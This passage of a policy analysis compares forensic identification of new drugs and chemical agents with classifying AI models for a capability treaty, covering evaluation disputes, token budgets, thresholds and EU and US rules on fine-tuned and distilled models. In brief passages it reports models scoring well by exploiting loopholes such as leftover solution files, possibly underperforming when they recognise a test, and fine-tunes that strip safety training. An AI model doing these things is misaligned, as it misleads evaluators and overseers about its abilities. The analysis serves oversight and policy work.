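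In *Collaborative harm reduction efforts lead to the first detection of 5-cyano isotodesnitazene*, Barra, Pereira and colleagues (2026) analysed a white powder from a service that tests drugs for the people who use them. A library search suggested three known nitazenes. The three strongest peaks in the spectrum matched, but several smaller ones didn't, so accepting the closest match would have meant naming the wrong drug. A high-resolution mass spectrometer then measured the mass to within about two parts in a million, which gave the molecular formula.

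The team found two substances with the right mass in Cayman Chemical's library. They differed in whether a chain of three carbon atoms was straight or branched. The mass spectrum pointed to the branched form, and NMR on 2 milligrams of powder confirmed it. The whole process took less than two weeks.

This case was fairly easy because the powder contained only the drug and citric acid, a supplier already had the right answer in its library, and the team had university partners with the right instruments. Many street samples are complex mixtures with only traces of the drug, and NMR needs a fairly pure sample. The state and local laboratories that GAO visited generally don't have NMR, which is expensive to buy and hard to use. A DEA regional laboratory can send an unknown substance to the agency's specialist laboratory, but officials at four state and local laboratories mentioned slow responses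 when they asked federal agencies to identify a drug or confirm its schedule.

The 1961 convention lists nitazenes individually. According to Barra and colleagues, governments added ten between 2021 and 2025, but not the one in the powder. Chemists had to identify the exact nitazene to find this out. If the convention had a class entry covering both the straight and the branched chain, the mass spectra might have been enough.

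### Other ways round a missing standard

An authorised laboratory can make the suspected substance itself, confirm its structure by NMR and then use it as a standard. This gives the strongest evidence, but the laboratory has to do much of the same slow work as a commercial supplier. According to *Detection of drugs of abuse*, some laboratories use a standard for a closely related drug until the right one is available. This helps them estimate how much of the new drug is present, but it can't show which isomer they have.

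NMR can also measure an amount without a standard for the drug. The chemist adds a known weight of another pure compound and compares the strength of the signals, which depends on the number of hydrogen atoms producing them. In a test described in slides on NIST's website, this method measured the purity of a sample of pentylone, a stimulant, as 99.5 per cent. The sample's certified purity was 99.8 per cent, give or take 1.5.

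Laboratories can share spectra much faster than samples. The Scientific Working Group for the Analysis of Seized Drugs (SWGDRUG), which the DEA sponsors, publishes a searchable library of mass spectra. In August 2026, the newest version on its website was from January 2025, so it probably lacks many of the 110 substances that countries first reported in 2025 and 2026.

The non-profit that runs the US early-warning programme keeps its old data files and searches them again. When its chemists identify an unknown substance, they can find out when it first appeared. This is useful for tracking a drug and could help a government decide which substance to name next, but the identification comes too late for an officer who had to release a package a year earlier.

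Software may eventually predict the spectrum of a molecule that nobody has made. Jonathan Forman, of the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, described this approach to the OPCW's scientific advisers in 2022, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at its Thirty-Fifth Session* (2022). A library could then include predicted spectra for a whole class, which would mean at least 3,516 spectra for the first family in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Many would be almost identical because they belong to isomers, so a search would often return several candidates instead of one. That can still be enough to show that a substance falls within the class, provided that all the candidates do and the predictions are accurate.

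Such programs are already fairly common as aids. GAO mentions one that recognises new fentanyl analogues from how they scatter laser light. But *Emerging Novel Psychoactive Substances (2020–2025)* stresses that statistical tools do not replace a chemist's interpretation.

### What a report can say, and who will accept it

A chemist who can't determine the position of the fluorine atom could write "fluorofentanyl, position not determined". Forensic scientists already group isomers when they plan their tests. *Recommended Scope for NPS Testing in the United States* (Krotulski, Ellefsen and colleagues, 2026) lists ortho-, meta- and para-fluorofentanyl on one line, and does the same for three forms of the stimulant methylmethcathinone. The list advises laboratories on what to look for, which is a less demanding purpose than providing evidence in a trial.

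The professional recommendations of SWGDRUG (2024) include a part on deciding whether a substance is an analogue or belongs to a structural class. A separate document on working out an unknown structure was only a proposal in 2024.

A report that names a class has to define it as the law does. In the United States, "a fentanyl analogue" would be too broad, because some analogues, such as benzylfentanyl, fall outside the 2018 definition.

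Accredited laboratories must validate a new technology before using it in casework, so they cannot easily improvise when they receive an unfamiliar powder. Pereira and colleagues report that the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes emphasises reference materials for accurate identification. They add that alternatives, including spectral databases and NMR, are increasingly necessary because new drugs appear much faster than certified standards.

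No US federal court rule specifically requires a reference standard. Under the rule on expert witnesses, the expert must have used reliable methods and applied them reliably to the case. A full NMR structure should meet that test more easily than a near match in a library or a computer-predicted spectrum. In a criminal trial, the evidence must also leave no reasonable doubt, and the defence can ask how the chemist ruled out isomers that the law doesn't cover. Officials who only have to decide whether to hold a shipment can act on weaker evidence, as US customs did when its laboratory identified UniChem's hormone compound "presumptively".

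### How the OPCW identifies chemicals

Inspectors for the Chemical Weapons Convention match a sample's spectrum against reference data in the shared OPCW Central Analytical Database, because they can't carry every nerve agent with them for comparison. This works well for chemicals that someone has already measured, but the database may not include new members of a chemical family.

When states add a class of chemicals to a schedule, the reference data can lag behind, as they did for the Novichok agents. By June 2022, two and a half years after states agreed to add these agents to Schedule 1, the OPCW laboratory had entered some of them in the database. Its senior chemist, Alexandre Bennett, told the advisory board that the reference data were still less complete than for other Schedule 1 chemicals. The laboratory depended on contributions and published research to fill the gaps, and some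 of the laboratories it relied on were unfamiliar with preparing and analysing such samples.

At the same meeting, the board discussed whether the new families were too broad. One concern was that the families, which allow carbon chains up to ten atoms long, would dramatically increase the number of chemicals laboratories had to deal with. Drafters can add thousands of chemicals with one line of text, and analysts then need either data on those chemicals or a reliable way to recognise the family.

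The OPCW uses proficiency tests to check whether laboratories can do this. It sends them samples such as soil, water, contaminated clothing or residue from a container, and they report what they find. A separate test uses samples such as blood and urine. By the time someone takes such a sample, the body has often broken down the original agent, so the laboratory has to find a breakdown product and infer the agent from it. A laboratory that meets the criteria for both testing and reporting can become an OPCW designated laboratory.

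An AI treaty could adopt the proficiency test more easily than the database. An organiser could train a model with a known, hidden ability, send it to several groups of evaluators and see which groups find the ability. This would test how well the evaluators elicit abilities without requiring them to recognise any model by name.

### Hemp and the problem of amounts

Some classes depend on how much of a substance is present, as well as on its identity. US law distinguishes hemp, a lawful crop, from marijuana by the amount of THC, the main intoxicating compound in cannabis. The 2018 definition of hemp allowed up to 0.3 per cent of one form, delta-9 THC, by dry weight.

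Congress changed this definition in November 2025. According to Vicente LLP's *2025 Federal Hemp Reclassification*, the new definition keeps the 0.3 per cent limit but applies it to total THC, which includes THCA, an acid in the plant that turns into THC when heated. Finished products may contain no more than 0.4 milligrams per container. The State of Minnesota's *Federal Hemp Changes* gave 12 November 2026 as the effective date, unless the federal government acted first.

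The new definition can change a product's status even when its composition stays the same. Hemp flower with 0.2 per cent delta-9 THC and 0.5 per cent THCA passes the 2018 test but fails the new one. A 4-gram sweet with 0.3 per cent delta-9 THC contains 12 milligrams, which is 30 times the new limit for a whole container. Two laboratories could reach opposite conclusions from the same measurements if one used the old definition.

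The definition also affects which method a laboratory can use. A gas chromatograph heats the sample, which converts THCA into THC. Under the 2018 wording, a careless analyst could therefore overstate the amount of delta-9 THC and misclassify lawful hemp as marijuana. The new wording makes this error less serious because both substances count towards the total.

But the new total also includes other cannabinoids with similar effects. Perkins Coie's *Shutdown legislation brings new hemp rules* explains that the health secretary determines which cannabinoids have such effects, and that those marketed as having them count too. The laboratory can measure each compound but can't calculate the total until somebody has decided which ones to include.

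The law also excludes from hemp any product containing a cannabinoid that the plant can make but that someone synthesised outside it. The natural and synthetic molecules can have identical structures, so even a perfect NMR result wouldn't show which one is in the product. An inspector would need other evidence, such as manufacturing records.

Every measured amount also has a margin of error. Suppose a laboratory reports 0.32 per cent total THC, give or take 0.03. The true figure could be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.35, on either side of the 0.3 per cent limit. The grower keeps the crop if the authorities have to show that it exceeds the limit, but the crop counts as marijuana if the grower has to show that it doesn't. According to NIST, a standard for assessing THC in suspected marijuana was still under development in early 2026.

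## Can AI evaluations settle a disputed classification?

Two chemists who disagree about a powder can each compare it with the same reference standard, but AI evaluators have no equivalent standard for a capability such as breaking into a well-defended network. A treaty that lists capability categories therefore needs another way to settle disputes. Disputes will arise, because developers and governments already report quite different results for the same model.

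### What could replace the reference standard

The nearest equivalent is a fixed set of tasks that every laboratory gives to every model. ExploitBench, one of the tests that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, CAISI, used in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), contains 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a description of each flaw and has to build an attack that uses it. However, the tasks in a fixed set can be faulty. The first version of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, had an error rate of 43 per cent in its first three tiers, and Epoch AI has to correct for this when it combines scores from different tests.

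Evaluators can also compare the disputed model with a well-known one. In May 2026 CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5. Such a comparison removes some errors, since a poor testing tool will probably lower both models' scores, though not always equally. The well-known model's developer may later withdraw it, so a treaty body would need its own copy.

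Another option is to measure models against human experts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* rates hacking tasks by how long an expert would need to complete them. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for those. The human baseline is therefore weakest for the most capable models, which a treaty would mainly concern.

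Finally, states could agree on an elicitation budget, meaning the computation, tools and number of attempts the model gets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* proposes "minimum informative budgets", which evaluators would find by checking whether extra computation still lets the model solve harder tasks. A treaty could combine these options, for example by classifying a model as controlled if it solves a given share of a fixed set of tasks within a stated budget.

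### Why a failure proves less than a success

A model that completes an attack in a test is capable of that attack. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but it may also have had too little computation, the wrong tools or a confusing prompt, or its safeguards may have made it refuse. A test score is therefore a lower bound on the model's ability.

AISI met this problem with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes attacks on two simulated networks. The model completed The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, in 3 of 10 attempts. It never completed Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems. AISI cautioned that this didn't necessarily show the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary computer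 network before reaching them. AISI also stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, when extra tokens were still helping.

Evaluators need to check successes too. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, warns that models sometimes score well by exploiting a loophole. They may find the answers online, for example, or in a solution file left in the test environment. Evaluators have to read the record of the run to rule this out. If they can, one success shows that the model has the ability, though not how reliably it can use it.

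### How far the set-up moves the score

The amount of computation allowed during testing has the largest effect on results. AISI measured the length of hacking tasks by the time an expert would need, and estimated the length at which the strongest models succeed 80 per cent of the time. The estimate was about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. If a capability category started at 8 hours, whether the same model fell within it would depend on the token limit.

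Extra computation raises scores much more on some tests than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with much higher token limits than usual. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, raising the limit from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added about 12 points to the average score. On HealthBench, a medical test, a similarly large increase added 0.3 of a point. On a set of hacking challenges, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. States could therefore be fairly flexible about the token limit for some tests, but they would have to specify it for hacking tests.

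A model's score also depends on how many answers it may submit. McFadyen and colleagues found that letting models try again within a run raised scores by 6 to 17 points, depending on the test. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and 9 points when it didn't. A test of hacking can reasonably include this feedback, because a real hacker usually finds out whether an attack has worked.

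Scores also depend on the software around the model, known as scaffolding. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, changing it moved scores on a popular programming test by up to 11 per cent for GPT-5 and up to 15 per cent for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. Computing resources can affect scores too. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running one Claude model on the same tasks under six limits on resources such as memory. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than with the strictest one. Some runs under strict limits crashed, but with more than about three times the recommended resources, the model also began to solve problems in ways that the tighter limits had ruled out.

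Simple question-and-answer tests give more consistent results. Epoch AI found that developers' own scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, match those of independent testers. When it varied the prompts and settings for one model, the score ranged from 74 to 80 per cent, a spread that chance could explain. But the abilities that worry governments mostly involve long tasks with tools, where the set-up affects scores more.

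### When evaluators disagree

DeepSeek's own tests put V4 Pro about level with American models released two months earlier, while CAISI's put it about eight months behind. The gap came largely from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent against 91 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, but on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, it scored 44 against 60. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, so the gap didn't come from a general failure to run the model properly.

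One possible explanation is contamination, meaning that the model saw a test's questions or similar material in training. Another is that V4 Pro really is weaker at long programming tasks. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, which strengthens its evidence. China would still have little reason to accept a private American test as conclusive evidence about a Chinese model.

Evaluators agree more when they test similar things. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, to be similar in hacking ability to Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026. AISI reached the same result on short hacking tasks, but on its longer simulated attacks it found GLM-5.2 closer to Opus 4.5, which is three months older. A treaty that used Opus 4.6 as its reference model would have to specify which kind of task counted.

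People can also disagree about whether a run succeeded. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) applied several scoring methods, including an AI judge, to the same 2,160 runs. Another method agreed with the AI judge on 78 per cent of the runs and with the test's built-in scoring on 76 per cent. When the AI judge scored a run twice, it gave the same verdict 98 per cent of the time, but this consistency does not show that its verdicts were right.

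Published results often include too little detail for anyone to trace the cause of a disagreement. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined 5,079 reported results for MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of general knowledge, and found that 98 per cent lacked at least one detail needed to reproduce them. A chemist's report with similar gaps would be easy to challenge in court.

### Tests that wear out

An AI test that becomes too easy as models improve has to be replaced with a different, harder test, whereas a good laboratory can replace a degraded chemical standard with more of the same substance. AISI's short hacking tasks are close to being too easy. Even when limited to 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt.

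A test is saturated when it can no longer distinguish the strongest models from one another. This is a serious problem for ranking models, but not always for classifying them. If the legal threshold is 50 per cent, a model that scores 100 per cent is in the class, regardless of how much more it could do. Saturation matters to a classification when the threshold is higher than the test can measure.

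Keeping the tasks private, as the International Network recommends, reduces contamination. But the developer then can't check the test for faulty questions, which is also a drawback of the secret American benchmark.

Models may also behave differently when something in a task suggests that it is a test. According to the International Network, evaluators can't rule this out just because a model never mentions being tested, and researchers don't yet have a settled way to measure it. A model that performed below its ability for this reason could produce the same results as a weaker model. This is another reason to be more suspicious of failures than of successes, since recognising a test doesn't by itself enable a model to write a working attack.

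### What the Mythos evidence shows

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it described a leap in both finding software flaws and exploiting them. An attacker needs both abilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence for each ability and reached a different conclusion about each.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests into a single index of how well models exploit security flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Anthropic's own analyses were consistent with this, since Mythos Preview often built attacks that let it run any code on the target, which earlier models rarely did. The evidence for a jump is good, but the interval is too wide to settle whether Mythos Preview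 would fall under a treaty covering models at least six months ahead of the trend.

Some of the early disagreement arose because people were discussing two versions under one name. Evaluators had tested an early version that was very close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners had a much stronger one. Several of the tests were also nearly saturated, which hid the difference. AISI's first results came from an earlier version too. The newer one completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6. These results don't prove that the earlier version could have completed Cooling Tower, but they show that a ruling has to identify the exact version tested, just as a chemist has to specify the isomer.

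Epoch AI had no unsaturated test for finding flaws, so it looked at how many serious flaws 21 organisations had recorded. The number was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, so people were also searching much harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much effort.

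There is some direct evidence that they could. AISLE, a security start-up, says that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw is easier if someone has already pointed the model to the right code. After the developers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had reportedly used other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. One program is a small sample, and one that has been searched so thoroughly may have few flaws left.

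Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, perhaps as good as an elite researcher, but that earlier models were also very good. Its advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

Whether Mythos Preview falls within a controlled class could therefore depend on how the entry is worded. If the entry covered models "substantially better than their predecessors at exploiting known flaws", Mythos Preview would probably qualify. If the wording were "finding unknown flaws" instead, the government would struggle to prove that the model qualified. An entry for models "as good as an expert at finding flaws" might cover Mythos Preview and several older models. An entry for models with "advanced hacking ability" would leave the decision to whoever classified the model.

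Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, also had mixed results. In the joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, it never gained full control of the target in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. But it completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. On this evidence, it would fall outside a category for models that can fully exploit a browser flaw, but inside one for models that can take over a small, undefended network without human help.

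### A score of 46 out of 100

Suppose a category covers any model that can solve at least 50 per cent of hacking tasks of a certain kind. Evaluators give a model 100 such tasks, one attempt each, and it solves 46. With a different 100 tasks it might have solved a few more or fewer. The usual approximate 95 per cent interval for its true success rate is

0.46 ± 1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 / 100) = 0.46 ± 0.098,

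or roughly 36 to 56 per cent. The threshold lies inside that range.

With 100 tasks and this interval, the burden of proof decides the outcome for every score from 41 to 59. In that range, the model is not controlled if the government has to show that the model reaches 50 per cent, but it is controlled if the developer has to show that it falls short. The government can prove its case only at 60 or above, and the developer only at 40 or below.

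More tasks would narrow the interval, but if the model kept solving 46 per cent, evaluators would need about 600 to bring the upper end down to 50 per cent. Repeating the original 100 tasks six times would narrow it less, because attempts at the same task tend to have similar results. The International Network suggests, as a starting point, using 70 to 80 per cent of the tasks to adjust prompts and settings and keeping only the rest for the final score. If that left 25 of the 100 tasks, the margin would double to nearly 20 points either way.

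The calculation also assumes that the 100 tasks are a fair sample of the tasks the treaty describes. *NIST AI 800-3*, a statistical report that Future Ethics summarises, warns that evaluators often confuse accuracy on the questions in a test with accuracy more generally. A model might have a precisely measured score on 100 browser attacks and do much better or worse on attacks against other software.

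The category must also state how many attempts count. If the model had an independent 46 per cent chance on each attempt at every task, its chance of solving a task within two attempts would be 1 − 0.54², or about 71 per cent, well above the threshold. A second attempt would add nothing if the model always solved the same 46 tasks and never the others, and real models fall between these two cases.

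Extra tasks can't make up for weak elicitation, any more than extra attempts can.

### Ways to get a firmer answer

Supporters of capability testing reply that no serious decision should depend on one score. Independent bodies could repeat the test, as laboratories do with a disputed sample. National institutes have begun to align their methods, and AISI describes a third joint exercise on testing AI agents, after exercises in November 2024 and February 2025. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* points to Euro NCAP, which has published standard crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Car makers take part voluntarily, partly because good ratings help them sell cars. An AI developer would have less reason to volunteer for a test that could place its model in a controlled class.

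When several teams test the same model, the highest verified score is often a better guide to its ability than the average, because poor elicitation usually lowers a score. But the highest score can also be high by luck. If the model above had a true success rate of 46 per cent and five teams each gave it 100 fresh tasks, the chance that at least one team would report 50 or more successes is about 75 per cent. A treaty body could use the highest score to choose the best set-up, then test that set-up again on new tasks.

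Drafters could also add a safety margin, for example by setting the legal threshold at 35 per cent if they think a model becomes dangerous at 50. The model that solved 46 tasks would then be in the class regardless of who had to prove it, because its whole interval is above 35. A model that solved 40 would become the borderline case. The margin would bring more harmless models into the class, and no single margin suits every test. Extra computation added almost nothing on HealthBench but let models complete hacking tasks seven times as long.

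Evaluators can also draw on several kinds of evidence. For Mythos Preview, these included benchmarks, simulated networks, counts of newly discovered flaws and reports from users. The evidence is most convincing when the different kinds agree, as they mostly did about the model's ability to exploit flaws. When they disagree, the treaty needs a rule for combining them. If one positive result out of three were enough, and each test had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly flagging a harmless model, about 14 per cent of harmless models would end up in the class. If all three had to be positive, a single badly run test could leave a dangerous model outside the class.

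When a category covers models that help people do harm, evaluators can run an uplift trial. They give some participants the model and others only the usual resources, such as internet search, and compare how well the two groups do. This is a more direct test of whether a model helps a novice than testing the model alone. But recruiting participants takes time, and they can't safely carry out the most dangerous tasks, so researchers have to use safer substitutes.

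Trials with people also tend to be small. Suppose 20 of 50 people succeed with the model, compared with 10 of 50 without it. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2 to 38. This suggests that the model helps, but not whether it helps a little or a lot. If the category requires "significant" help, the classification may again depend on who bears the burden of proof.

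### What stays the same in a chemical sample

A chemist may be unable to tell which of three isomers is in a bottle, but the choice of test doesn't change which one is there. Two competent laboratories with good enough instruments should identify the same structure.

An AI model's weights are just as fixed, but what people can do with them depends partly on the available tools and computation, both of which improve after the test. AISI notes that as the cost per token falls, abilities that were once too expensive to use may become widely accessible.

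A finding that a model is outside the class should state the budget and tools the evaluators used, and should expire after a fixed time, as South Korea's export rulings do. A finding that a model is inside the class because it has the ability stays valid longer, since an unchanged copy of the model can still do what it did in the test.

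## Do fine-tuned, distilled or scaffolded systems inherit a model's status?

Companies fine-tune AI models on their own documents, hobbyists compress them to run on laptops, and rivals train smaller models on their answers. Nearly everyone who deploys a model connects it to other software. A treaty body that places a model in a controlled class therefore needs a rule for the systems derived from it. It also needs one for systems derived from models it has cleared, since someone may later add the ability that testers looked for and didn't find.

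### Descent, amount of change or a fresh test

The simplest rule is that anything made from a controlled model is controlled too. The costly part of making a capable model is the original training, and anyone who starts from the finished weights benefits from that training without paying for it. If a small alteration were enough to leave the class, an owner who wanted to escape control could make one in an afternoon. Officials would also only need to know where a model came from, so they wouldn't have to test it. US export controls already work a little like this for some computers, which are controlled because of the chips inside them. But the rule has no natural limit. It would cover a spelling checker trained on a few thousand sentences from a controlled model, and anything later made from that spelling checker.

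Status could instead depend on how much somebody has changed the model. The developer's assessment would stand until someone made a substantial change, and whoever made that change would be responsible for the result. If a law firm teaches a model legal vocabulary, for example, a second full assessment will probably find nothing that the developer's missed. This rule would give thousands of small firms some certainty, but it works only if the measure of change tracks danger. Legislators have mostly used training compute as the measure.

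Evaluators could also ignore a model's origins and test it afresh. A small model distilled from a dangerous one would stay out of the class if it couldn't hack, and a fine-tuned version of a harmless model would enter the class if it could. This is the fairest rule, and the most logical one for a class defined by ability. But it requires the most work, because there are far more derived models than anyone could test properly, and most of them are harmless. Failing a test is also weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

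The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models lets a company that has fully assessed one model skip some of the work for another that is "similarly safe or safer". Broadly, the second model must score no higher than the first on quick benchmarks, raise no new kind of danger, and have no known difference in design, abilities or safeguards that would increase the risk. This works well for minor updates but less well for a fine-tune aimed at one narrow skill, because quick general benchmarks may not measure that skill.

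### What each kind of change does

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights that a model already has, and it can take very little compute. The model in the earlier example has 200 billion parameters and took 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens, roughly a hundred books, takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10⁷ = 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or one two-millionth of the original training. That is too little to teach a model much new knowledge, but it can change what the model does with the knowledge it has. The clearest case is a short fine-tune that undoes an open model's safety training, so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. This makes an existing ability available to anybody without adding a new one.

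Longer training after the initial run can add real ability, as it did for the three Claude Sonnet models with almost identical pretraining losses.

Distillation leaves the original model, or teacher, unchanged. The new model, or student, may start from random weights or from the weights of another model. It usually acquires much of the teacher's skill on the kinds of task in its training examples, and less on others. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published several small models made by training other developers' open models on the answers of R1, its reasoning model. They were much better at mathematics than the models they started from. Because their weights came from one model and much of their skill from another, a rule based on descent would have to specify which kind of descent counts.

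Scaffolding doesn't change a model's weights or use training compute. Epoch AI found a swing of up to 15 per cent between scaffolds, but this probably understates what scaffolding can do, because Epoch AI compared one working set-up with another. A model that can't run commands can't attack a network by itself, however much information about networks it can provide, but the same weights may be able to do so with a terminal, a memory and a loop that allows repeated attempts.

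### The European Commission's one-third rule

Under the EU's AI Act, a company can turn someone else's model into a new one, but the Act doesn't specify how much change that takes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a company that modifies a model as the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion for a significant change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

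If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of a legal threshold. This is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The Commission normally considers a model general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10²³ operations.

| What the modifier knows about the original | Compute above which the modifier becomes a provider |
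|---|---|
| It took 5 × 10²⁵ operations | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Only that it has systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Only that it is a general-purpose model without systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² |

A fine-tune of 10²³ operations is far larger than most firms would attempt. For the model in the first row, it amounts to 0.2 per cent of the original training compute, so it falls far below the threshold even if it makes the model much better at hacking. The same fine-tune crosses the threshold in the last row, where the original model is weaker.

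The Commission uses a relative threshold because training on a given amount of new data takes more operations for a larger model, in proportion to its number of parameters. A fixed threshold would therefore cover some changes to large models but miss equally thorough changes to small ones. The relative threshold is a sensible measure of how thoroughly someone has retrained a model, but a poor measure of danger, since a small change to a very capable model can matter more than a complete overhaul of a weak one.

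artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* makes a similar criticism. It warns that the line may miss modifications that substantially change a model's behaviour and risks without much computing, and points out that the one-third figure is only indicative. The general test is still whether the change is significant, so the Commission could in principle apply it to a small fine-tune with large effects. The European Commission's *General FAQ* leaves less room for this. There, modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they exceed one-third, and most fine-tuning stays outside. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

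Modest changes can also add up. Suppose five firms in turn work on the model that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and each adds 1.5 × 10²⁵. The final model has taken two and a half times as many operations as the original, but no firm has added a third of what it received. Or suppose a model took 8 × 10²⁴ operations and another company adds 2.5 × 10²⁴. The total is above the 10²⁵ line for systemic risk, but the addition is less than a third, so by the figures alone nobody has become the provider of a new model. The Commission could still designate such a model if it found out about it.

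The estimates are also rough, because the guidelines accept a figure that the provider believes to be within 30 per cent of the true value. A modifier that reports 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold in the first row, might have used 1.95 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

The Commission concedes that few modifications may meet the criterion at present and describes it as mainly forward-looking. A modifier who does meet it normally only has to document the modification and the data used for it. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one also has high-impact capabilities, and the modifier must notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks. The EU therefore uses the amount of change to decide who is responsible for the modified model, and the original model's status to decide how to classify it.

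### When the developer changes its own model

Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pretraining run and includes everything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the final text is more definite than the draft because it adds that further development by the original provider never produces a new model and that the compute threshold applies only to downstream companies.

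The Commission chose this broad reading because developers repeatedly distil, compress and merge models, so it is hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. The reading works in EU law because the duties are continuous. A provider must keep its documentation up to date and keep assessing systemic risk for as long as the model is in use. If the model started below 10²⁵ operations, the provider must keep counting operations and notify the Commission when later training will take it past that threshold. If the Commission has accepted that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, the provider must notify it again after any substantial change in the facts behind that decision.

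A treaty that required a single determination before release could not safely use the same definition. The early and later versions of Mythos Preview differed enough that one completed an attack the other had never finished. They would presumably count as one model under the EU's reading, so clearing the early version would also clear the later one unless the treaty required a new test.

It isn't always obvious who has changed a model. Many companies let customers fine-tune a model through an online service, where the customer supplies the examples but never receives the weights. The Commission decides such cases individually and regards control over the weights as a potentially important factor. CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes a later FAQ from the Commission's AI Office, in which who has which duties depends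 partly on how much the model was modified and who controls the resulting system. The office has mostly relied on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those fail. Many borderline cases will therefore probably be settled privately, leaving other companies with no published ruling to follow.

### Adding up the compute in California and New York

California's SB 53 counts the computation used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model trained with 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations exceeds the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations if it then receives another 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York's RAISE Act now has nearly the same definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

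Counting total compute avoids the problem of the five firms, because a modification can't reduce the compute already used. It also means that a fine-tuned copy of a frontier model is still a frontier model, however small the change. But the new owner doesn't seem to take on the developer's duties. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. A start-up that spends a few thousand dollars fine-tuning a downloaded frontier model hasn't used that much. It would apparently hold a frontier model without being a frontier developer, although Cooley advises firms that modify such models to check whether the law covers them.

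Both states require a new transparency report when a developer releases a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. New York leaves large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a change is substantial enough, which extends self-classification from products to changes. Out of Control's *More on SB 53* criticizes California's wording for not settling whose modifications count. The rule clearly covers changes by the original developer, but an unrelated company could also substantially modify an open model, perhaps without the original developer's knowledge.

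### Distillation clauses

New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed, went further. It counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the distilled model's computing cost more than $5 million. At $2 an hour for an H200 chip and 40 per cent utilisation, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, less than 4 per cent of the general threshold. The clause would therefore have covered models that fall below every ordinary compute limit in the United States.

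The distillation clause covered only models distilled from a frontier model that qualified through its own compute and cost, so a model distilled from a distilled model fell outside it. The definition of distillation also required the new model to be smaller than the old one and to have "similar or equivalent capabilities". The clause appeared to depend only on descent, but applying it would have required someone to compare the two models' abilities.

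The March 2026 amendment removed the clause while bringing the law into line with California's. In both states, a distilled model now counts only if its own training exceeds 10²⁶ operations. The teacher's training is irrelevant unless the student starts from the teacher's weights.

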